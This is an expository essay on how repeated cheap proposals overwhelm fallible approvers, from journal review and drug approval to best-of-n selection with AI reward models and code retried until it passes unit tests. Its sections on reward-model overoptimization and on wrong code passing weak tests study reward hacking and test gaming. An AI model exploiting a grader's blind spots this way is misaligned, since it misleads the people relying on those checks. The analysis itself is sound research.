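# Cheap repeated proposals to a fallible approver, and what fees, quotas and rejection penalties do about them

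## How repetition defeats an approver who is usually right

Many institutions rely on a *proposer*, the person or AI system that generates candidates and submits them, and an *approver*, the person, model or automatic test that accepts, rejects or scores them. For example, a company asks a regulator to license a drug, a researcher submits a paper to a journal, or a programmer offers a change to a shared code base. Approvers make mistakes, and the most important one here is the *false approval*, the acceptance of a proposal that the approver should have rejected. The letter f stands for the share of bad proposals that the approver accepts.

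An approver with an f of 5% turns away nineteen bad proposals in twenty, which is often good enough while proposals take work to make. Generative AI reduces the work of making proposals much more than the work of checking them. The online repository arXiv, where researchers post papers ahead of journal review, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026) gave these figures in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* when arXiv announced new limits on submitters, and added that the September 2026 papers alone generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris also says the former "practical limit" on how fast one person could write papers is now "up for debate".

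Checking has not kept pace with demand. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, cites data from a large journal submission system in which researchers accepted 43% of invitations to review in 2018 and 22% in 2024. Invitations more than doubled over the eight years the data cover, so the total amount of reviewing probably did not fall.

This kind of volume does harm in three ways. Mistakes add up over many tries, selecting among many candidates favours those that benefit from lucky errors, and the approver runs short of attention, which raises f.

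### Errors accumulate

Suppose a proposer sends in n bad proposals and each has the same chance f of passing, independently of the rest. The chance that the approver rejects all of them is (1−f)^n, so the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1−f)^n.

With f at 5%, the chance of at least one false approval is 64% after 20 tries and above 99% after 100. A more accurate approver postpones the problem, since the chance takes 100 tries to reach 63% at f = 1% and 1,000 tries at f = 0.1%. In general, the chance is about 63% once n reaches 1/f.

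The same chance can never exceed nf, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. This bound holds even if the proposals are not independent, as long as no single proposal has a chance above f. When nf is small, the bound is also a good estimate (at f = 0.1% and n = 20, the exact figure is 1.98% and the bound is 2%). An approver who wants to keep the total risk over 20 tries at or below 5% can do so by bringing f down to 0.25%, which statisticians call a Bonferroni correction.

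The approver seldom knows n, the number of attempts, and n changes with the approver's standard. *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values* (McCloskey and Michaillat, 2020) models a researcher who studies an effect that does not exist. The researcher collects a fresh dataset, runs a test with a 5% error rate, and repeats until a test is significant or a deadline arrives. If γ is the chance of finishing each round before the deadline, the share of reported results that are false positives is 0.05/(1 − 0.95γ). The paper's estimates of γ, based on records of how many social-science and medical studies researchers abandon, range from about 0.73 to 0.91. At γ = 0.8, the error rate is 21% rather than the test's nominal 5%.

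A stricter test helps, but it also makes the researcher try more often, so a correction based on the old number of tries is too weak. Once the researcher has adjusted, the test needs a nominal error rate of about 1% to keep the real rate at 5%. As further tries become free and unlimited, γ approaches 1, the error rate approaches 100%, and no finite threshold is strict enough. Making proposals easier to generate moves the process toward this limit.

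How much repetition helps depends on what changes between tries. A filter that applies a fixed rule will reject the same file on Tuesday that it rejected on Monday, so the chance of success stays at f however large n becomes. A noisy approver may accept an item it rejected before. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) note in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS twice gave the same papers to two committees, and that the second committee rejected half of what the first had accepted. Resubmitting a borderline paper unchanged is close to making a new random draw.

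A proposer can defeat a fixed rule by varying the item. The rule accepts some bad items every time and rejects others every time, and f is the share of the proposer's usual bad items that it accepts. If the proposer draws variants at random, each has chance f of being accepted, so the formula holds even though the rule itself involves no chance. A proposer who learns from each rejection can raise the chance for later tries above f, and the bound nf, calculated from the original f, then no longer protects the approver. Repetition can also gain the proposer less than the formula suggests if the tries are too similar, because small variations on a rejected item mostly fail for the same reason. McCloskey and Michaillat show that their corrected threshold still holds when successive tests are positively correlated in this way.

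Approvers often respond by checking more than once, and whether this helps again depends on whether their errors are slips or blind spots. If an approver makes random slips that give any bad item a 5% chance of passing each check, a majority vote of three checks cuts false approvals to 0.7%. If the 5% consists of particular bad items that pass every time, three checks leave it at 5%. For AI judges, the evidence leans towards blind spots. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) notes that an answer that fools a judge once tends to fool it again, and tends to fool other judges too. Where most wrong answers fool most judges, extra votes make the verdicts worse. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) makes a corresponding distinction in theory. Independent repeated checks of one candidate make a verdict more reliable, but repeatedly drawing new candidates is a search, and the guarantee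 for the checks does not carry over to it.

### Taking the first that passes

An approver with many candidates can accept the first one that passes or score them all and accept the highest-scoring one, and the two methods fail in different ways.

Consider taking the first that passes. Let p be the share of candidates that are good and t the chance that a good one passes. Each attempt ends in a good acceptance with probability tp and in a false approval with probability f(1−p). *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) adds these up over every attempt at which the first acceptance could come, and finds that the accepted candidate is bad with probability

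f(1−p) / (tp + f(1−p)).

For a given check, the share of accepted candidates that are bad depends on the quality of the pool, not on the number of attempts. *Odds Law* (2026) expresses this in odds. One check multiplies the odds that a candidate is good by t/f, where t is the rate at which good candidates pass and f the rate at which bad ones do, however the proposer produced the candidate. Suppose good candidates always pass and f is 5%, so the check multiplies the odds by 20. If half the candidates are good, fewer than 5% of the accepted ones are bad. If one in a hundred is good, the odds go from 1:99 to 20:99, and 83% of the accepted ones are bad.

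In this example, then, repetition does its harm on the hard problems, where good candidates are rare. An approver who allowed only one attempt would mostly accept nothing, and would know that no answer had been found. With unlimited attempts, the approver eventually accepts something, and it is usually wrong. Many rejections before an acceptance are therefore a warning sign. The first acceptance takes 17 attempts on average in the second pool, against two in the first. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found a corresponding pattern when human experts rechecked AI answers to mathematical problems. Answers that had passed an automatic check were wrong more often on problems that needed more attempts.

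### Selection favours errors

Suppose the approver scores every candidate and keeps the highest-scoring one. This is called *best-of-n*. The *score* is meant to measure the candidate's *true value*. Even when the scores are right on average, the top one is usually too high, an effect called the *winner's curse*. The name comes from auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the prize. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) traces the idea from auctions into management and machine learning.

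We can derive the size of the effect in the simplest case. Let each candidate's true value V and the approver's error E be independent, each following a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The score is S = V + E. Variances of independent quantities add, so S has variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41.

The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average. The top score among 100 candidates is therefore about 2.51 × 1.41, or 3.5. How much of that is real? For normal variables, the expected true value behind a score s is

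s × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E)),

which is s/2 when the variances are equal. The symmetry makes this plausible without algebra: V and E contribute to the sum on identical terms, so on average each accounts for half of any score. The approver chose by looking at scores alone, so knowing that this candidate came top tells us nothing more about V than its score already does. The winner of 100 scores about 3.5 and is worth about 1.8. The rest is luck.

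| Candidates | Top score | True value of the top scorer | True value of the best candidate in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

In this model, the winner's true value keeps rising with n, so an approver who wants only the best available candidate benefits from looking at more of them. But the gap between the winner's score and its true value also rises, so an approver who takes the score at face value overestimates the winner by more as n grows. Whether true value keeps rising in general depends on how often very large errors occur, which the discussion of reward models covers.

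The general result does not require normal distributions. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) gave the effect its name in decision analysis and showed that selection alone produces it, even when every individual estimate is unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019) sets out the proof in two lines in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. It compares the option with the highest score, which is the one chosen, to the option that is truly best. The chosen option's true value is no higher than the best option's, and its score is no lower, so its score exceeds its value by at least as much as the best option's score exceeds its own value. The best option's excess averages zero because the scores are unbiased. The chosen option's score is therefore, on average, at least as high as its true value.

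The curse is worst when the candidates are equally good and their scores differ only because of error. Smith and Winkler calculated that the expected disappointment in this case is 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options and 1.54 with ten. Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their 2007 correction raised the figure from 0.22 to 0.54 for three options spaced one standard deviation apart. Shared errors also reduce the disappointment, because an error that raises every score equally doesn't affect which option is chosen.

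Their remedy is to discount the scores before reading them. In the example above, the approver would halve each score and correctly expect 1.8 from the winner. This works only if the approver knows how large the errors are relative to the real differences, and makes no systematic errors that selection would favor. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) tests how much selection can inflate predicted gains. It simulates the assignment of refugees to cities, using data built so that no assignment could raise employment above what random placement achieved. A standard method still showed gains of about 60%. It trains a predictive model, picks the assignment with the best predictions, and reports those predictions. Published studies of the real problem had reported gains of 22% to 75%. Those gains could still be real, but the simulation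 shows that numbers of this size can appear when there is no gain. The paper also shows that choosing with one model and evaluating with a separately trained one does not reliably fix the problem, since both can be wrong about the same cases.

### Attention runs out

The analysis so far holds f fixed as n grows, but f is unlikely to stay fixed when the approvers are human. According to *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026), if researchers produce k times as many plausible manuscripts and the number of reviewers does not change, the time available to check each one falls roughly as 1/k. Arbuzov and colleagues put the 2026 NeurIPS review at 30,709 submissions and some 184,000 expert hours, or about six hours a paper. If submissions doubled again with the same reviewers, each paper would get about three hours.

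With less time per proposal, an approver certainly gets worse at telling good from bad, but which error grows depends on which decision is easier to make. A hurried approver may reject whatever looks doubtful, including good proposals. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that institutions under excess load tend to go on approving. Throughput looks normal from outside, while reviewers pass or refuse submissions in batches, or judge them by the applicant's reputation. The paper argues this without measuring it (data on human vigilance come with the case of permission prompts), but if it is even partly right, false approvals grow faster than volume. Their expected number is n, the number of bad proposals, times f, the rate at which bad proposals are approved. Twenty bad proposals at 5% yield one false approval. If doubling the volume also doubles the error rate, forty at 10% yield four.

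Worse judgement may also attract more proposals. *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) models researchers who submit a paper to a leading journal only if their chance of acceptance, multiplied by the reward, exceeds the cost of submitting. If the reward is five times the cost, they submit down to a 20% chance. Noisier review weakens the link between quality and acceptance, so more researchers with weak papers find it worthwhile to submit. The extra papers force editors to overwork their best reviewers or use less accurate ones, which makes review noisier still. In a related model by Liu and Tan, summarised in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), the system heads for a sharp collapse, and only more precise reviewing can stabilise it. Both results are theoretical, so they show that such a loop can exist but not how strong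 it is at any actual journal.

### Putting a price or a limit on proposing

One remedy is better checking. For example, *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic filter that rejects as many invalid AI-generated solutions as it can while keeping wrongful rejections of valid ones below a set limit, so that experts have less to read. The other remedy is to restrain proposers. The labour of writing a manuscript used to provide some restraint, because people who must spend months on a paper write fewer of them and choose more carefully. Four devices can partly restore that restraint.

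A *fee* is a charge the proposer pays for each proposal, whatever the decision. A *deposit* is a sum the proposer hands over with a proposal and gets back if the proposal proves valid. A *quota* limits how many proposals someone may make in a period or have open at once. A *rejection penalty* is a consequence the proposer faces only if a proposal is rejected, such as losing a deposit or being temporarily banned.

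*Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) records that several of these measures came into use in 2026. On 1 October, arXiv began to limit each submitter to two papers a month. The *California Management Review* had introduced a submission fee a month earlier, after finding its existing caps insufficient. arXiv still received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). A per-submitter quota does not limit the number of submitters.

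A fee deters a proposal, good or bad, when it exceeds the prize multiplied by the proposal's *approval chance*, the probability that it will be accepted. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where the fee is the cost of a clinical trial. A trial costs $10 million, and an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of passing it. If approval brings $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective expects a return of only $5 million, so it doesn't run the trial. If approval brings $1 billion, the expected return is $50 million, and the company goes ahead. If companies then test twenty ineffective drugs for every effective one, and an effective drug has an 80% chance of passing, 56% of the approved drugs will be ineffective. The regulator can deter these trials again by cutting an ineffective drug's chance of passing to 0.5%, which lowers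 the expected return to $5 million.

Under this rule, if tries are independent, a proposer who finds the first try worth making will keep trying until one passes. At f = 5% that takes 20 tries on average, so one false approval costs 20 times the price of a try. Cheaper generation therefore makes smaller prizes worth pursuing. The prize must exceed $1,000 when a try costs $50, but only $1 when a try costs five cents.

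Proposers act on their own estimate of the chance of approval, which can be too high. Lawford cites a survey at a large computer science conference where the median author put the chance of acceptance at 70%, when the conference accepted about 25%. A fee that would deter someone who knows a proposal is bad may not deter someone who is sure it is good.

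## Choosing the best of many AI answers with a reward model

Chatbot developers cannot ask a person to grade every answer, so they train a *reward model* on human judgements and use its scores instead. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual method. People read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it until its scores fit the choices. The standard assumption, called the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, is that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

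1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b))),

where a and b are the two scores. A lead of one point means that people prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a lead of two points means 88%. Only the differences matter, because adding ten points to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged.

In best-of-n, the reward model is the approver. The language model generates n answers to a user's prompt independently, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Neither model needs further training, and the only setting to choose is n.

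A reward model is most reliable on answers like those in its training data. Suppose one answer in a thousand has an odd feature that earns it a very high score it doesn't deserve. A user who gets a single answer will almost never see one of these. With n = 1,000, the pool contains at least one 63% of the time, and whenever it does, the system returns one. This is worse than the basic winner's curse, where the winner's score was too high but its true value kept rising with n, because here true value can fall. *Overoptimization* means selecting so hard on a score that true value levels off or falls, and many papers call the fall *reward hacking*.

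### A large model in place of human judges

Measuring overoptimization requires the true value of a great many answers, and human grading on that scale is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true values. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They ran best-of-n using the smaller models' scores and checked the gold score of each winner. As n grew, the winner's gold score rose and later fell, while its score from the smaller model kept rising.

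To describe the curve, they needed a measure of how far selection moves the output away from the language model's ordinary answers. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

where log is the natural logarithm. The derivation is short. Let u be the share of all possible answers that score below a given answer. For an ordinary answer, every u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the winner of n, the probability density at u is n·u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 candidates must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this density over all winners, which is log n + (n − 1) times the average of log u. For the winner of n, log u averages −1/n, and the formula follows.

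With d = √KL as the distance, the gold score fitted the curve

R = d(α − βd).

R is the winner's average gold score, on a scale where ordinary answers have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The coefficient α is the initial gain per unit of distance, and β sets how quickly that gain falls. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so R peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). At twice that distance, R is back at zero, and the winner is on average no better than an ordinary answer.

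For example, take α = 1 and compare β = 0.25 with β = 0.4. These values are chosen for easy arithmetic and do not come from the paper.

| n | KL | d | R if β = 0.25 | R if β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 | −0.84 |

With β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, where KL = 4 and n is about 147. Going past it does little harm, since the answer picked from 1,000 candidates is nearly as good as the one picked from 147. With β = 0.4, the peak is at about n = 12, and by n = 1,000 the gain is almost gone. A modest difference in the reward model therefore greatly changes the safe number of candidates.

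Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it predicted the gold scores well. Larger reward models had a smaller β. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from selection, because its ordinary answers were already better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. When the researchers trained language models against the reward model by reinforcement learning, the gold score also rose and then fell, along a slightly different curve.

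Independent bell-curve errors, as in the earlier winner's-curse example, cannot explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to answers unlike those in the training data. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep adding points for length long after extra length stops helping.

The gold model is itself a reward model, so the experiment counts any mistake it shares with the smaller reward models as true value. The researchers also note that their language models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warn that the curves may not hold for models that can.

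### The hacking threshold

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) distinguish four ways true value may change as n grows. It may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. When it rises and then falls, they call the n at the peak the *hacking threshold*.

The threshold is the n that solves

∫ v(u) (1 + n log u) u^(n−1) du = 0,

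where v(u) is the average true value of answers at score percentile u, and the integral runs from 0 to 1. The term in brackets is positive only when u is above e^(−1/n), which is roughly the top 1/n of answers. Raising n slightly makes those answers more likely to win and all others less likely. At n = 100, then, a larger n pays only if the top 1% of answers by score are truly better than the answers they would displace.

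The curve can have more than one turning point, although Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that it has at most one for any bounded, non-negative true values. For example, if the only good answers lie between the 60th and 70th percentiles of score and between the 99.8th and 99.9th, the formula n·u^(n−1) gives a 10% chance of returning a good answer at n = 1, 13% at n = 2, 3% at n = 10 and 23% at n = 1,000, after which the chance falls towards zero. The theorem does hold if v(u) changes direction at most once, which is plausible for many reward models. A developer who doesn't know whether v(u) meets this condition should test a wide range of n rather than stop at the first decline.

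### When the top scores carry no information

When n, the number of answers, is large, the quality of the selected answer depends on how often the reward model makes enormous errors. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as the value grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that heavy-tailed errors can eliminate the whole gain from selection.

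That example, in which the score is true value V plus error E, shows why. An answer that scores 10 might have V = 5 and E = 5, or it might be an ordinary answer with V = 0 and E = 10. If V and E both follow standard bell curves, as they did there, the even split is about 70 billion times as likely, because two fairly extreme values are far more probable than one very extreme value. If E is instead heavy-tailed, so that doubling a large error, here from 5 to 10, makes it only 16 times rarer, the result reverses. A true value of 5 is still about 270,000 times rarer than a true value of 0, so the ordinary answer with the huge error is now about 17,000 times as likely as the even split.

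Kwa and colleagues prove that when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, raising the score required for selection makes the average true value of the selected answers approach the average of all answers, as if they had been picked at random. If the independent errors are light-tailed, the average true value of the selected answers rises without limit, provided there is no upper bound on how good an answer can be.

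Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, the 7-billion-parameter model Starling, gave answers from a chat model scores that came close to a bell curve. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, and light-tailed errors that were independent of true value would never produce the fall that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of true value, but they don't rule out that the reward models in the 2022 experiment had heavier tails than the open ones.

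Choosing the highest-scoring answer can fail even without heavy-tailed errors if the size of the error depends on the answer's quality. Suppose the reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but adds a large, normally distributed error to mediocre ones. Its scores are right on average at every level of quality, but with enough candidates, the highest score almost always belongs to a mediocre answer with a large positive error.

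### A race between right and wrong answers

The same mechanism appears in problems with checkable answers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) models best-of-n as a competition between correct and wrong answers. If a share p of answers is correct, a pool of n contains about np correct answers and n(1 − p) wrong ones. The system succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct answer outscores every wrong one.

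Suppose the scores of correct answers follow a bell curve with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and those of wrong answers follow one with mean μw and standard deviation σw. The highest of n draws from a bell curve is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n). When n is small the means decide the race, and when n is large the standard deviations do. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers have the wider spread, accuracy rises at first and eventually falls to zero. Setting the two maxima equal gives the approximate n at which the wrong answers catch up:

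n* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) ).

This estimate shows how much small differences in σw matter, though it ignores p and isn't exactly where accuracy peaks. Suppose correct answers score 1 point higher on average and σc = 1. Wrong answers then catch up at about n = 23 if σw is 1.4, but at about n = 268,000 if σw is 1.2.

Moving from n = 1 to n = 2 helps if a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time, and hurts if it does so less often. Reward models learn from pairwise comparisons, and developers commonly test them the same way. Good results on such a test show that a little selection will help, but they are weak evidence about the extreme scores that determine which answer is chosen at large n.

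Yano and colleagues tested the theory on 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers for each and six reward models. In 71% of cases, correct answers had the higher mean score and wrong answers the wider spread, the condition under which the theory predicts that accuracy eventually falls. Yet overall accuracy kept rising up to n = 8,192 for the four reward models with full results in the paper's appendix. With one of them, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, it rose from 33.5% at n = 32 to 39.5% at n = 8,192. Either accuracy on many problems starts falling only beyond n = 8,192, or the scores stop following bell curves at the extremes. On the subset of problems where reward hacking occurred, accuracy with the same reward model fell from 15.7% to 4.9%.

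### Fewer candidates, random numbers and discounted scores

The simplest remedy is to lower n, which works like a quota on proposals. This quota is easy to enforce because whoever runs the system sets n directly, but it is hard to know what value to choose.

HedgeTune, a procedure by Khalaf and colleagues, finds the threshold by solving the equation given earlier. It needs true values for a sample of answers, which a developer might get from a slower and better judge. It can also tune a softer rule that picks one of the n candidates at random, favoring those with higher scores. In a test where the reward model was wrong only about its top-scoring 5% of answers, the tuned soft rule raised average true value by 10% over plain best-of-n once n reached about 50. In a second test, with small reward models trained on a larger model's labels, the tuned soft rule reached the peak value and did not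 decline afterwards. Where the reward model's scores ran opposite to true value throughout, the best setting ignored them.

The stopping rule by Yano and colleagues needs no true values. After the 32nd candidate, the system starts fitting two overlapping bell curves to the scores. It assumes that the curve with the higher mean belongs to correct answers, which was true in 89% of cases. It stops generating if the other curve is wider and the number of candidates has already passed the estimated n*.

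With a planned n of 8,192, the rule saved between 21% and 32% of the compute for the four reward models, and overall accuracy stayed within about a tenth of a percentage point or improved. The rule only partly protected against reward hacking. On the hacked problems for the Skywork model, accuracy was 8.6% with the rule and 4.9% without it, but stopping at 32 candidates would have given 15.7%. Stopping at 32 on every problem, however, would have lowered overall accuracy by six points. Different problems need different values of n, and the scores alone identify the right one only roughly, as one would expect given how sensitive n* is to the estimated spreads.

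Randomizing n offers limited protection against a faulty score. Best-of-Poisson, also by Khalaf and colleagues, draws a fresh n for each prompt, equal to one plus a random number from a Poisson distribution. The method gets almost the highest average score possible for a given KL distance from ordinary answers, with an excess distance of at most 0.007, but the score is the wrong target when it is faulty. In their experiments, true value rose and then collapsed as the average n increased, just as it did with a fixed n, so a developer still has to find the right average.

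A more direct remedy is to lower the scores that the reward model has little basis for. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The network makes larger errors on unusual answers than on familiar ones, so its error measures how unusual an answer is. The system subtracts a multiple of that error from each answer's score and picks the answer with the highest result, a method called *caution*. A network that reproduced the representation too well was worse at detecting unusual answers, because its error was low on those too.

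They tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter language model and up to 512 candidates per question. They trained the small network only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, then tested it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and a varied set of reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Score minus penalty | Penalty alone |
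|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Caution removed most of the decline on GSM8K and raised the peak. On the other two benchmarks, the system did better when it ignored the reward model and picked the most typical answer, which suggests that this reward model was bad at those tasks. Part of the benefit may come from formatting. In an example from the paper, the reward model's top choice among 1,000 answers was long, wrong and in the wrong format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. A penalty on unusual answers suits problems where correct answers look alike, but it could do more harm where the best answer is original. These benchmarks do not test that.

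### Is best-of-n a good method at all?

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that, even with a well-chosen n, best-of-n can give a lower average true value than another way of using the same imperfect reward model. They measure how far a selection method falls short of an ideal answerer. Part of this shortfall is unavoidable and depends on ε, the typical size of the reward model's error on ordinary answers, and on the *coverage* C, which measures how much more often the ideal answerer gives its answers than the language model does. If the ideal answerer always gives one particular answer, and the language model generates it once in 100 tries, C is 100. For any selection method, however many candidates it uses, there are cases where the shortfall is at least a quarter of √C × ε.

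Best-of-n can match the best achievable guarantee under the strict condition that the ideal answerer gives no single answer too much more often than the language model does. It cannot in general when only the average C is limited, and in both cases a large enough n makes it worse. Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm that also penalizes departures from the language model's ordinary answers. They prove that it achieves the best possible guarantee and that extra candidates do not degrade it. In their experiments, its accuracy held steady as n grew, while best-of-n's accuracy fell. But it seldom did better than best-of-n with a well-chosen n, and Yu and colleagues call it too conservative in practice.

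Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion by measuring success differently. (Adam Block is a co-author of both papers and of the one on caution.) They use the *win rate*, the chance that the selected answer is truly better than an ordinary answer from the same language model, with a tie counting as half. They measure the reward model's error as the rate ε at which it ranks two ordinary answers wrongly. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, meaning that no method has a much better worst case.

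Their proof uses a bound similar to the bound nf for repeated tries. Best-of-n returns any given answer at most n times as often as the language model generates it, so the harm from wrong rankings is at most about nε. A larger n increases that harm but also makes the pool more likely to contain an excellent answer, so the best n balances these two effects.

The verdicts differ because win rate doesn't measure the size of a loss. An answer that is slightly worse than usual and an answer with lethal medical advice each count as one loss. But a few terrible answers can sharply lower the average true value, and the proof that best-of-n is suboptimal depends on rare answers with large effects. When answers are simply right or wrong, the two measures agree, and both papers find a well-tuned best-of-n optimal. The dispute therefore matters for tasks where answers can be better or worse by degrees,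 such as advice or open-ended writing, and the right measure depends on the stakes. Win rate is reasonable for a writing assistant, where a bad draft does little harm. Where a single false approval can do great harm, average true value is the safer measure, and by that measure best-of-n is suboptimal.

Sriraman and Block agree that too large an n causes reward hacking on either measure, and they propose a simple fix. The system generates N candidates, ranks them by score, and returns one at random from the top 1/M. With M = 20 and N = 1,000, it picks from the 50 highest-scoring candidates. Selection is then about as strong as in best-of-20, however many candidates the system generates. Extra candidates therefore no longer do harm, but they help little, since the guarantee improves only by a term that shrinks as 1/N. Capping the score has a similar effect, because the system must choose at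 random among all the answers that reach the cap. The developer must still choose M, which takes the same knowledge of the reward model's errors as choosing n.

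## Code regenerated until it passes its tests

Programmers check code with *unit tests*, short programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. A suite of unit tests only passes or fails each candidate, so a system can't use it to rank candidates as it could with a reward model's scores. The usual method is therefore to generate solutions one at a time and keep the first that passes.

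Tests cover only some inputs, so wrong code can pass. In one case, a model had to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. Its function also truncated every number to a whole number, so 2.7 became 2. The tests contained only whole numbers, so the function passed.

### The ceiling on retries

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured how often incorrect code passes its tests. The study used two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP, each with an ordinary test suite and a larger one that other researchers added later. The ordinary suite acted as the approver. The researchers collected at least 200 solutions per problem from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, then ran the ones that passed against the larger suite, which was hidden from the models, to see which were really correct. They dropped 28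 MBPP problems where every passing solution from every model failed the larger suite, because the suite itself was probably wrong.

More tries make it likelier that something passes, but not that a passing solution is correct. The share of passing solutions that are correct is therefore a ceiling on what retries can achieve. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives the exact formula for a single problem. Suppose each try is correct with probability p, and the tests accept every correct solution and a share f of wrong ones. A try then passes with probability s = p + f(1−p), and the chance of having a correct answer after at most n tries is

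(p/s) × (1 − (1−s)^n).

As n grows, the second factor approaches 1 while the first stays fixed, so the product approaches the first factor. If p is 13% and f is 25%, that limit is 37%, and the product is already 33% after five tries.

A weaker model therefore cannot catch up with a stronger one by retrying if the stronger model's first answers are correct more often than the weaker model's passing answers. Stroebl and colleagues found that many models were in this position relative to GPT-4o, the strongest they tested. The less often a model was right on its first try, the more often its passing solutions were wrong, and the relationship was nearly linear. It was steeper on problems with poor tests, which made up 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of the 321 MBPP problems in the analysis.

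A weak model's passing solutions can be wrong more often than a strong model's, even though tests catch more of its errors, because it produces far more wrong solutions for each correct one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reanalysed the HumanEval data and found that the ordinary tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o, presumably because a strong model's errors are closer to being right. If the strong model is right 90% of the time and the weak one 10%, then at those rates of false approval about 3% of the strong model's passing solutions are wrong, against 12% of the weak model's.

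These models are all old now, so their percentages are of historical interest. But the ceiling follows from arithmetic and applies to any model whose tests sometimes accept wrong code, as long as each attempt starts fresh. Coding agents often read the failed test and revise their code, which may lead to a real fix or to code that satisfies only that test. Stroebl and colleagues did not study revision.

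### Why later successes are less trustworthy

Across a set of problems, passing solutions become less reliable with each round of tries, because the easy problems are soon finished.

In this example, 58 of 100 problems are easy and 42 are hard. The model is right on 87% of tries at an easy problem and 13% of tries at a hard one, and the tests accept a quarter of wrong solutions. Stroebl and colleagues estimated these values for the model Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. The table shows the average results for the 100 problems as the model retries each one until a solution passes.

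| Try | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Share of acceptances that are wrong | Problems left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9 | 11.0 | 16% | 33.1 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 6.1 | 42% | 18.4 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 58% | 11.7 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 62% | 7.6 |
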